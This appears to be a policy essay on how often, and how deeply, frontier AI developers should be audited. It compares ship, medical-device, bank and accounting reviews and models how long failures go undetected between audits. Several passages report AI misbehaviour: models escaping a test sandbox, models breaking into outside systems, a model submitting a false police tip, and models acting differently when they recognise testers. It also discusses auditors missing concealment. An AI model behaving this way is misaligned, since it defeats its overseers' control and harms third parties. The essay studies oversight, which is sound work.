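A cargo ship's safety construction certificate lasts up to five years. Each year, within three months of the certificate's anniversary, a surveyor makes a general inspection of the structure, machinery and equipment. Around the second or third anniversary, a deeper intermediate survey replaces the yearly one. On ships more than five years old, for example, the surveyor goes inside some of the ballast tanks to check for corrosion. The outside of the ship's bottom needs at least two inspections in five years, no more than 36 months apart. A full renewal survey starts the next cycle.

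Owners can spread some of this work over five years. Classification societies offer a "continuous survey" of machinery, in which the surveyor examines about a fifth of the items each year. No item goes more than about five years without an examination, and the ship avoids a long stay in port.

The cycle depends on a rule that the owner may not alter the surveyed structure, machinery or equipment without permission from the government whose flag the ship flies. An accident or important repair leads to an additional survey, which can be general or partial. If the owner misses a yearly or intermediate survey, the certificate becomes invalid.

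Passenger ships have to undergo a renewal survey every 12 months. A well-run cruise ship may be in better condition than an old freighter, but far more people could die if it sank.

### Medical devices in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a European government has authorised to assess them. A certificate lasts at most five years, and the notified body must reassess the manufacturer before renewing it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the five-year limit with periodic reviews.

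The notified body audits the manufacturer at least once every 12 months to check that it still follows its approved quality system. It also examines a sample of the technical files for medium-risk devices, so over time it sees a range of products without reading every file each year. For higher-risk devices, the manufacturer must update its own safety report at least yearly with what it has learned from patients and doctors.

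At least once every five years, the notified body must also make an unannounced visit to the manufacturer or, where appropriate, a supplier. It tests a sample of devices or checks the production process, and it may not tell the manufacturer its plan for these visits. European regulators began to favour unannounced visits after a scandal over the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone and hid the evidence when its auditors were due. In 2013 the Commission recommended an unannounced visit at least every three years. The later regulation made these visits compulsory but lengthened the interval to five years.

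A manufacturer that plans a substantial change to its quality system or range of devices must tell the notified body first. The notified body then decides whether to conduct another audit. Some changes to a high-risk device need approval before the manufacturer can sell the new version.

### Bank examinations

American bank regulators must conduct a full on-site examination of each insured bank at least once every 12 months. Examiners look at the bank's capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market changes, and give it an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

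Small banks in good condition can go 18 months between examinations. Congress raised the size limit to $3 billion in assets in 2018. To qualify, a bank must also be well capitalised and well managed and have one of the top two ratings. It must not be subject to a formal enforcement action or have changed hands in the past year. A bank that no longer meets these conditions returns to the 12-month cycle, and regulators can examine any bank sooner if they see a reason to.

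Between examinations, each bank files a detailed quarterly financial report known as a call report. Because banks use common forms and accounting definitions, a regulator can compare hundreds of similar banks and notice if one has an unusual rise in overdue loans. At the next examination, examiners can check the reports against the bank's own records. The largest banks also have resident examiners, who work there all year.

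Bank regulators vary the time between examinations but keep each examination full. Certification firms instead return every year for a shorter audit. For a frontier developer, shorter annual audits seem safer if they include the controls most likely to have changed. With full examinations 18 months apart, outsiders would spend a long time looking only at the company's reports.

### Which of these devices would suit frontier AI?

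Rotating which parts reviewers check each year saves time if the skipped parts stay roughly the same until their turn comes. A ship's pumps wear out slowly, and surveyors know what a sound one looks like. Some of an AI developer's arrangements, such as the rules on who can approve a release, may be stable enough to check every second or third year, but the permissions of its internal agents change too quickly for that. Rotation also requires an agreed list of items to rotate through. FedRAMP has one, but each AI developer writes its own framework, and there are no accepted audit criteria yet that could serve as a shared list. A workable version for AI would check fast-changing controls, such as agent monitoring, access to model weights and release safeguards, in every interim review and rotate the rest.

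Longer intervals between full audits for good performers are harder to justify for AI developers. Regulators can give a sound bank more time because hundreds of banks failed after the 2008 financial crisis and in earlier ones, which showed regulators what tends to go wrong first. No AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind that these laws aim to prevent, so nobody knows which early signs to trust. A developer's good record may also be a poor guide to its next model. IAF (2008) allows certification firms to design a lighter programme for a company after it has demonstrated conformity for at least one complete certification cycle. A cycle normally lasts three years, so much of the evidence from an AI developer would be about models it no longer uses.

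Because of the size limit in banking, a bank with $500 billion in assets cannot qualify for the 18-month interval however good its record, and a passenger ship cannot qualify for a five-year one. In both cases, the possible damage outweighs a good record. These AI laws cover frontier developers because of the harm their models could do, so by the same reasoning those developers should be the last companies to get longer intervals.

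Regular company reports work best when every company measures the same things. A call report is useful partly because "overdue loan" means much the same at every bank. Frontier developers have no equivalent measures of how often an agent gets around a restriction or how close a model is to helping with a biological weapon. If one developer reports four serious agent incidents in a quarter and another reports none, the second may be safer, or it may define incidents more narrowly or monitor for them less closely. Even before good measures exist, regulators could copy FedRAMP's fixed list of topics and its signed statement when there is nothing to report, so that readers don't mistake a blank space for good news.

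A surprise visit to a factory works because the inspector can take a device off the production line and test it that day. At an AI developer, much of the equivalent evidence is in logs and software settings, which a visitor cannot see without an account. If Northmoor needs two weeks to give reviewers access, it gets two weeks' notice of the visit. Developers could instead prepare accounts in advance and let reviewers activate them without warning. This could give reviewers the immediate access that surprise visits mainly depend on, though they would also need enough technical knowledge to navigate the systems quickly.

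Frontier AI needs forced renewal most, but a fixed schedule is a poor trigger for it. A five-year ship certificate is credible because the ship stays largely the same and the owner needs permission to alter it. An AI developer changes its product all the time and needs no such permission. Brundage and colleagues suggest "live certification", in which each certificate lists the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company makes the model available. A material change would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. They cite a precedent in aviation, where an organisation must apply to amend its certificate if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

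Live certification would need a workable definition of a material change. FedRAMP's categories show that regulators can write one, but the definition has to fit the risk, since a new model that is a minor change for data security can be a major one for public safety. Live certification would also need monitoring. If Northmoor's certificate had required working logs for internal agents, it should have lapsed in May of year 1, on the day an engineer switched them off. But Northmoor's automated checks covered only the public model, so the certificate would have stayed in force until someone checked the internal logs.

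## How much assurance do interim reviews and company reports give?

Assurance is the confidence a reader can take from someone else's check. A company's own unchecked report offers the least. An outsider can add some by reading the report and judging its reasoning. A reviewer who also questions staff and looks for implausible figures can give limited assurance, and an auditor who gathers enough direct evidence for a positive opinion gives reasonable assurance. An interim review of an AI developer could be any of these three kinds of outside check, so readers can tell little from the name about whether it would find a fault like Northmoor's missing logs.

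### A company report without an outside check

Company reports can contain serious admissions. In August 2026, Anthropic published a long risk report covering the period up to July 15. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the report's disclosure that classifiers, programs meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon, did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. Anthropic had first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025. In the report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", and revealed an unreleased internal model.

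The main advantage of a company report is that employees can look anywhere. Anthropic's employees could check contractors' chats, which an outside reviewer might never have thought to ask about. But the public account came out fifteen months after the failure began and, like the quarterly summaries that some laws require, covers only what the company found and chose to include.

### What a lighter review consists of

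Accountants have long done reviews that are lighter than full audits. American listed companies publish accounts every quarter, but outside auditors fully audit only the yearly ones. They review the quarterly ones under AS 4105, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees American audit firms.

The reviewer begins with what the audit firm already knows about the company, much of it from the last annual audit. The next step is to consider which errors are likely and the PCAOB leaves the reviewer to select questions and comparisons accordingly. Typically the reviewer will:

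- compare the quarter's figures with the previous quarter, the same quarter a year earlier and the company's forecasts
- ask managers about anything unusual, such as a large sale in the last days of the quarter or a suspicion of fraud
- read the minutes of board meetings
- check that the published figures agree with the company's accounting records
- obtain a signed letter in which managers take responsibility for the accounts and confirm what they have told the reviewer

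The reviewer does not normally count stock, test whether controls work or write to customers to confirm what they owe. The reviewer also does not usually need independent evidence for managers' answers, unless something suggests that the accounts are wrong.

Suppose a company that usually sells $100 million of software a quarter reports $130 million. The reviewer asks about the jump, and the finance director explains that a large customer signed early, which fits the board minutes and the sales forecast. The reviewer may reasonably stop there. In the annual audit, an auditor would probably read the contract and ask the customer to confirm it, and might then discover a side letter that lets the customer return everything in January. If the company had overstated its sales by $2 million instead of $30 million, the reviewer might not have asked any questions.

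The reviewer's conclusion is therefore limited to whether they are aware of any material changes that the accounts need, which accountants call negative assurance. The PCAOB says a review's purpose differs significantly from an audit's. When a reviewer tells the company about the quality of its accounting methods, and not just whether they are acceptable, the PCAOB allows comment only on the effects of the events, transactions and changed estimates considered in the review.

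An auditor has to do more before giving reasonable assurance, which *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The auditor must gather enough evidence to make the chance of a wrong opinion appropriately low, whether the accounts are misstated through error or fraud. Auditors must not settle for "less than persuasive" evidence or assume that managers are either honest or dishonest.

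Quarterly reviews of financial accounts would be hard to copy in AI because developers lack the standard measures that make accounts easy to compare. Someone reviewing an AI developer would therefore depend more on managers' answers, which are the weakest evidence in a review.

### Do quarterly reviews improve the accounts?

Canada is a good place to study interim reviews because listed companies there can choose whether to have their auditor review their quarterly accounts, and must tell investors if they don't. *Benefits and Costs of Auditor's Assurance* (Bédard and Courteau, 2015) compares companies that had reviews with those that didn't, using unexpected accruals to measure the quality of their accounts. An accrual records income or costs before or after the cash changes hands, and unusually large accruals can be a sign that managers are manipulating profits.

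Bédard and Courteau did not find that reviewed accounts were better on this measure, though the companies with reviews paid higher audit fees. The reviews may still have helped, because companies chose whether to have one. If those with more complicated finances were more likely to buy a review, it could have improved their accounts without making them better than everyone else's. Unexpected accruals are also a rough measure that can miss real errors. Every company in the comparison had a full audit each year, so the study tests what a light review adds to an annual audit. It does not show how useful a light review would be if full audits were three years apart.

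An older American study found a benefit from timely reviews. Before regulators required timely quarterly reviews in 2000, some companies had their auditor review each quarter as it ended, while others had all the quarters reviewed together at the end of the year. Michael Ettredge and colleagues compared these groups in *The Effect of the External Accountant's Review on the Timing of Adjustments to Quarterly Earnings* (2000). Companies with timely reviews tended to make corrections during the year, while the others were more likely to leave them until the fourth quarter. However, the companies chose when to have their reviews, so the better-run ones may have preferred timely reviews.

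The American result is more relevant to AI because the main purpose of an interim review is to find problems sooner. Correcting an error in May instead of December is useful even if the yearly accounts end up the same. Those seven months could matter far more when a developer's safeguards have failed than they do to an investor. But the corrections were to accounting entries, which an experienced accountant can often question from the figures alone. Neither study gives much reason to expect a review based on questions to find a broken software control.

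### Four levels of assurance for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion. Each level includes the access available at the level below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, with some safeguards switched off; selected documents; a few interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; deliberate concealment |
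| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; records of computing use; past incidents; staff from several departments | Negligence; departures from policy in the areas examined; selective use of favourable test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any process or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
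| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Unlike a review of quarterly accounts, AAL-1 involves some direct testing, in which the auditors attack the model to try to get dangerous answers out of it. They might conclude that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. For everything else about the company, they rely heavily on its own statements. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call this an audit.

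At AAL-2 the auditors use the company's documents to save time but base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's internal tests and check that the model they examine is the one customers use. They still assume that the sampled areas are typical of the rest and that nobody is actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 they mostly drop the assumption about deception. AAL-4 draws on arms control treaty verification and is meant to work even against a company determined to cheat.

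The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, were not available when the proposal came out in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. The estimated cost starts at $300,000 for an AAL-1 engagement and reaches several million dollars a year for the highest level.

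An interim review is mostly supposed to find out whether daily practice has drifted from policy since the last visit. As the table shows, AAL-1 auditors cannot detect this. They could test a new model well, but they would probably not notice that an engineer had switched off the logs. If the full assessment uses AAL-2, it would be better for an interim review of compliance to apply the same methods (reading logs, repeating tests, talking to staff in several departments) to fewer things than to switch to the cheaper AAL-1. The reviewers could then reach a firm conclusion about five important controls, and would have to make clear that they knew nothing new about the others.

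### Designing a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues divide the design of a third-party compliance review into six choices. A developer has to decide who does the review, what information they see, how they judge compliance, how much outsiders learn, how the findings affect the development and release of models, and when reviews happen. Each choice has a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option.

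A developer can do a lot on some of these six choices and the minimum on others. Suppose Northmoor hires a famous accounting firm, shows it only policies and board minutes, and publishes its whole report. The public would see a respected name and a great deal of detail, but the firm would have had little chance of finding a control that had stopped working. Now suppose Northmoor hires a small technical team, lets it read the company's logs, and sends the findings only to the board, which must answer them before the next release. Outsiders would learn almost nothing, but the company might be safer. The information available to reviewers probably affects what they find more than any of the other choices, and the rules for responding to findings determine whether anyone fixes the problems.

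Homewood and colleagues note that more ambitious reviews can expose secrets, take up money and staff time, and damage a company's reputation. For these reasons, among others, a developer might prefer a light review between full assessments even if it intends to follow every rule.

### What internal auditors can add

Internal auditors are company employees who check the work of other departments and report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Jonas Schuett argues that internal auditors could find risk management practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

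Internal auditors have a great advantage over outside firms because they are at the company between outside visits. An internal auditor at Northmoor could have an account on the logging system and check every Monday that records from the internal agents were still arriving. That would take a few minutes and would have reduced the sixteen-month delay to about a week. An outside firm would need a contract, a security clearance and someone to show it where the logs are before it could do the same.

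Schuett also warns that senior managers can gain influence over internal auditors, that audits add friction, and that audits work only if the auditors can recognise bad practices. At an AI developer, the people with the right technical knowledge may be the people who built the safeguards. Outsiders also have no reason to trust an internal audit report more than any other company report until an outside reviewer has checked some of its work. Accountants already do this. Under a separate PCAOB standard, outside auditors consider how competent and objective a company's internal auditors are before using their work. An interim reviewer of Northmoor could repeat ten of the internal auditors' checks and, if all ten came out the same, place some weight on the other two hundred.

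### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The fullest public example of a light review in AI is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It assessed one section of the August 2026 report on behalf of METR, the research group that had also helped investigate OpenAI's agents. The reviewers describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the argument made sense but could not independently check whether its facts were true.

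In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do something harmful without anyone noticing. It expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about, and considers it very unlikely that a severe misalignment runs through all of a model's behaviour without the company knowing. To support this last claim, it cites its experience with earlier models, how it trained the current ones, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, and tests of the models' alignment. It also claims that if a model did misbehave, the company's safeguards would probably limit the damage in most of the cases it considers. These safeguards include automated monitoring of internal use, restricted environments for agents and reviews of code changes.

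Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

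A reviewer can accept a conclusion while rejecting most of the argument for it. A bridge inspector might think the engineer's calculations are poor but still be sure the bridge will hold this winter, because only bicycles use it. That confidence would not extend to lorries. Similarly, METR's agreement applies to models of a certain strength. It gives little assurance about the next generation, whose safety would depend more on safeguards and alignment. Anthropic lists some of the same dangers among the limitations of its assessment, including that relevant capabilities could change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

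Readers of the public version of Anthropic's report could not have reached all of METR's conclusions, because it omits some examples that Jurkovic and colleagues saw in the internal version. Those examples led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies can have good reasons to withhold such examples, which might help someone evade the monitoring, but here the omissions made Anthropic look better prepared than METR thought it was. A reviewer can correct such an impression without testing anything, by reading the private version and reporting that it is less reassuring.

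Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic's comments, so the veto probably did not distort this review. It would matter more across many reviews, because if companies could block the harshest ones, the public would see only the milder ones and would not know how many were missing. METR expects different terms for its future work.

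METR's other reviews of Anthropic give some idea of what more access and time can add. For its March review of a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted version, then wrote a second review after Anthropic sent a revised report. This exchange was itself useful because Anthropic could strengthen its public report in response. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, examined the company's claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR received additional non-public materials and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It kept this assessment in an updated version of the review, although METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

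In November, METR reviewed the equivalent section of the August report with much greater access, including extensive non-public data as well as the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but METR also thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer can act on that finding, since crossing a threshold should lead to specific precautions. The two autumn reviews covered different subjects, so access alone may not explain the difference between them. Still, a reviewer who has only the company's argument can do little more than find weaknesses in it, and needs data to show that a model may have crossed one of the company's thresholds.

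None of these reviews was likely to find the missing filters on contractors' chats. METR's March review appeared while the filters were still missing, but it covered sabotage by models rather than misuse by people. A reader who saw that an independent group had examined Anthropic's safety in March could easily have assumed that the review covered the company's safeguards in general.

### Facebook's two-yearly privacy assessments

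Facebook's experience shows that assessments done on schedule can still guarantee little. In 2012 the company settled charges from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required an independent assessment of its privacy programme within 180 days and then every two years for twenty years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC for the assessments.

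In 2014 a researcher's quiz app on Facebook collected data from the people who installed it and from their friends, most of whom had never heard of the app. The data reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook later estimated that as many as 87 million people were affected. Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015 and asked for the data to be deleted. Most of the public found out only from further news reports in March 2018.

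PwC's assessments covered this whole period. In 2017 the firm reported on the two years to February 2017, which included the month when Facebook learned of the transfer. It concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to provide reasonable assurance that they protected users' information, which is wording used for a high level of assurance. But the assessors started from management's own description of the privacy programme and its controls, so they could miss a danger that the programme handled badly. They could correctly find that Facebook operated its listed controls and still miss that those controls did not stop an app developer from passing on data about millions of people.

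In 2019, Facebook agreed to a new settlement with the FTC that included a $5 billion penalty. The settlement kept the two-year interval between assessments but required the assessor to rely on independent fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and not primarily on statements by Facebook's managers. It also gave the FTC the power to approve and remove the assessor, who must report to a committee of the board every quarter. The FTC could easily have demanded the same assessment every year, so it apparently saw the main fault in the evidence and the assessor's independence. More frequent assessments by the old methods might only have produced more favorable reports.

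### A six-month interim review of Northmoor

Suppose Northmoor adds a review in October of year 1, six months after its full assessment. Two reviewers have three weeks to find out whether anything important has changed and whether the company still follows its safety framework, which relies on 200 controls.

1. Read the full assessment and list the faults that Northmoor promised to correct.
2. Ask for a current list of models, internal agents and major changes since April.
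3. Compare the figures in the last two quarterly reports, such as the number of incidents and of exceptions to the rules, and ask about anything odd.
4. Interview the head of safety, two engineers and the manager who approves releases.
5. Choose 20 of the 200 controls at random and look for direct evidence that each one works.
6. Repeat one of the company's own safety tests on the public model.
7. Obtain a signed statement from managers that they have disclosed all significant changes and incidents.
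8. Report to the board and the regulator whether anything has come to their attention that suggests Northmoor is not following its framework.

The review has some value. It would probably reveal that Northmoor had repaired only four of the six faults from the full assessment, because the reviewers know exactly what to look for. They might also notice a release without the right signature. An engineer who has been worried since the summer could tell the reviewers.

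The fifth step is the only one with much direct testing of controls, and a sample of 20 is small. If three of the 200 controls have stopped working, the probability that the sample contains none of them is

(180 × 179 × 178) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198) ≈ 0.73

so the reviewers would miss all three almost three times out of four. To have a 90 percent chance of including at least one, they would need to test 107 controls, more than half the total. A random sample is a good way to find out whether a company is careless in general, since a developer with 60 broken controls would almost certainly be caught. It is a poor way to find one or two serious failures, which is another reason to check the most important controls at every visit.

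Three other failures would probably escape the review even if all 200 controls passed.

The first begins in June, when Northmoor hires contractors to rate its model's answers using a separate tool. Nobody connects the biological weapons filter to that tool. A similar thing happened at Anthropic. The control in the framework reads "the filter runs on the public product", which is still true. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake portfolio blindness, where auditors examine the most visible system and assume that the others resemble it.

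In August, a research team makes a more capable version of the model for its own use and allows it to run code without approval. The team regards it as an experiment and doesn't add it to the list of models that the reviewers work from. The manager who signs the statement in step 7 hasn't heard of the new version either, so the statement is wrong even though the manager believes it.

The last failure is in the pathogen test. Northmoor's staff ask the model each question once and record a score of 70 percent, below the company's limit of 90. A skilled tester could get 93 percent by breaking the questions into steps and letting the model use a search tool. The reviewers repeat the test exactly as Northmoor runs it, get 70 percent and report that they have reproduced the result.

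Some of these failures are harder to find than others. To find the missing filter, the two reviewers could ask for every route by which anyone can send the model a prompt, and try one forbidden request on each. This might take an afternoon, so they could add it to their October visit without extending it. To find the unlisted model, they would need records of computing use to compare with the list, and someone able to read them. The pathogen test would need specialists and probably several weeks, so it belongs in the full assessment or in a separate review before each release.

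## How much goes unexamined between full audits?

The faults missed in Northmoor's October review will last until a later reviewer finds them or something goes wrong. How long that takes depends mainly on how often reviewers come and how likely they are to notice a fault on each visit.

### The arithmetic of detection delay

Suppose failures begin at random times, full audits take place every T months, and each audit has a probability p of finding a failure that exists by then. When a failure begins, the next audit is on average T/2 months away. If the auditors miss the failure, it lasts another T months until their next visit, and possibly T more after that. Finding it takes 1/p audits on average. The first comes after T/2 months and the other 1/p − 1 follow at intervals of T, so

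mean detection delay = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

If each audit finds four out of five existing failures (p = 0.8), a failure goes undetected for 0.75T on average. That is 9 months with yearly audits and 27 months with audits every three years. Audits that found every failure would shorten the delay by only a third, to 6 and 18 months, because a failure would still go undetected until the next audit.

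Some failures last much longer than average. When audits happen every three years, one failure in five goes undetected at the first audit after it begins, so it lasts at least three years.

The delay also determines how many undetected failures a company has at once. If four serious failures begin at Northmoor each year, it will have about three undetected at any moment with yearly audits (4 × 0.75 years) and about nine with audits every three years (4 × 2.25 years).

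### How much time interim reviews save

If full audits stay three years apart but interim reviews at months 12 and 24 each have a 0.4 chance of finding the failure, the mean delay before detection falls from 27 months to about 15.6. Failures that begin in the first year after a full audit go undetected longest, at 19.3 months on average, compared with 16.2 for the second year and 11.1 for the third, when the next full audit is close.

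| Chance that each interim review finds the failure | Mean delay with full audits every three years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27 months |
| 0.2 | 20.4 months |
| 0.4 | 15.6 months |
| 0.6 | 11.9 months |
| 0.8 | 9 months |

By this calculation, even a fairly poor interim review helps a lot. Raising the chance of detection from 0 to 0.2 saves more than six months, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 saves about three.

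For a failure that interim reviewers cannot see, such as a model missing from the list they work from, the mean delay stays at 27 months. If half of all failures are like this, the overall mean is about 21 months. Meanwhile, two clean interim reports may have made outsiders overconfident.

### Where the formula goes wrong

In the formula, each audit has an independent chance of finding a failure. In practice, auditors who miss a failure once often miss it again for the same reason. Suppose interim reviewers always find 40 percent of failures and never find the other 60 percent. Their average success rate is still 0.4, but the mean delay rises from 15.6 months to 18.9. If full audits also never find some of those failures, the formula fails completely, because those failures will last until someone other than an auditor finds them.

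An audit team without the right specialists is likely to miss things. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that a team cannot audit a development role that has no counterpart on the team. More frequent visits by the same team would not fix this.

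The formula also assumes that nobody hides anything. If managers steer auditors away from a weak spot and halve the chance of discovery to 0.4, the mean delay becomes 2T, which is two years with yearly audits and six years with audits every three years. A model may also mislead auditors without anyone at the company intending it. Krywko describes research by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, in which frontier models behaved differently depending on whom they identified as the user, and tended to be more cautious with AI lab employees. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their visible reasoning that they have identified the user, which will make the problem harder for testers to spot.

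Failures may not begin at random times either. If a company postpones risky changes until the auditors have left, its failures will tend to begin soon after an audit. If they all began the day after an audit, the mean delay would be T/p, which is 15 months with yearly audits and 45 months with audits every three years.

Some faults end before any auditor arrives, perhaps because the company retires the model. If a fault lasts six months and an audit has an 80 percent chance of detecting a fault that is present, yearly auditors have a 40 percent chance of catching it in progress (0.5 × 0.8), and auditors who come every three years have about a 13 percent chance. Auditors can also find past faults by reading old logs, if the company has kept them.

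### How far AI moves between audits

The calculation so far assumes that the company doesn't change. One measure of how fast AI changes is METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, on tasks that mostly involve software. In January, METR (2026) described an older trend, from 2019 to 2025, with a doubling time of around seven months. Over three years, these two rates lead to very different time horizons.

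| Time since the audit | Growth in task length, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | About 3 times | About 1.8 times |
| 1 year | About 10 times | About 3.3 times |
| 3 years | About 1,000 times | About 35 times |

The three-year figures are arithmetic, not a forecast. The best public models now reach about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Multiplying that by 1,000 gives 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work, and nobody has tasks that long to test a model on. Even current measurements are rough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

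AI also does less well in everyday work than on these tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates from company data that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's tests gives task lengths more than 30 times as long. Naam also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the test trend would predict.

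This is a good reason to distrust the thousandfold figure, but the slower measures still show a lot of change that an auditor could miss. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. An auditor's decision in March that internal agents needed little supervision because they usually failed at such tasks would have been badly out of date by October.

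As models take on longer tasks, the main effect on an audit is that the safeguards it covered may no longer be adequate. An engineer can review an agent's work every hour if the agent stops every hour, but that safeguard gives little protection once the agent works unattended for a week. Risk does not grow in proportion to task length, however, so a model that handles tasks ten times as long is not ten times as dangerous.

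Progress may also be speeding up, in which case a fixed interval covers more change each time. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At that rate, a year between audits covers about as much progress as two years used to. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate had been about 1.7 in a recent Anthropic document and rose once METR included newer internal models. Outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most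 informative.

### One developer's year

Anthropic released at least seven new models between February and early November 2026, or about one every five or six weeks, though some went only to selected partners. They were Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (counted here as one), Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and a new Haiku. The Indian Express reports that three more models, still unreleased, finished training between July and October. METR's investigation took 11 weeks, so at least one of those three was probably still in training when the investigation began. An auditor who finished work in January would have examined none of these models in finished form.

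Anthropic's controls also changed, often without its having to rewrite its safety framework. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in April, the company froze changes to its models' training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for problems such as letting a model cheat, and rebuilt its process for reviewing them. After the incidents in July, it paused its cybersecurity tests, added software that can block dangerous actions, and gave outside testers new practices to follow.

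Most of these changes were probably improvements. But an audit completed in March would have described a review process that no longer existed in May, and a reader could not have told from the report whether the new process was better.

### Two incidents in July 2026

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after it was sent, and stopped the automated test that had produced it. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on October 7. In The Pulse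 of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the police call the delay "unacceptable".

Seventy-two days is still much shorter than the nine-month average for yearly audits. A yearly audit on a random date would have had about a 20 percent chance of falling in that period, and an audit every three years about 7 percent. The auditors would also have had to look at the right test, and an interim review would have had the same difficulty.

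A check before the test began could have prevented the incident. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or make purchases, but had not prohibited submitting forms. A reviewer who read those instructions with real websites in mind might have noticed the omission. Software that flagged every form sent to an outside site could have alerted someone within minutes. A reporting deadline could address the nine days Anthropic took to tell the police, but more frequent audits could not.

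The other incident, the Hugging Face break-in, began when OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment. OpenAI disclosed it on July 21. A safety group sued OpenAI, which says the suit has no merit. OpenAI says its researchers' recorded work on safety and alignment rose 77 percent from January to September and grew faster after the incident.

A scheduled audit of either kind would probably not have prevented this. The models exploited a flaw that nobody knew about, so an auditor checking the environment against its design could have found no problems. A specialist team trying to break out of the environment before the test would have had a better chance of finding the flaw, and live monitoring might have stopped the models once they were outside.

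OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own test records, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. In each case, a misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

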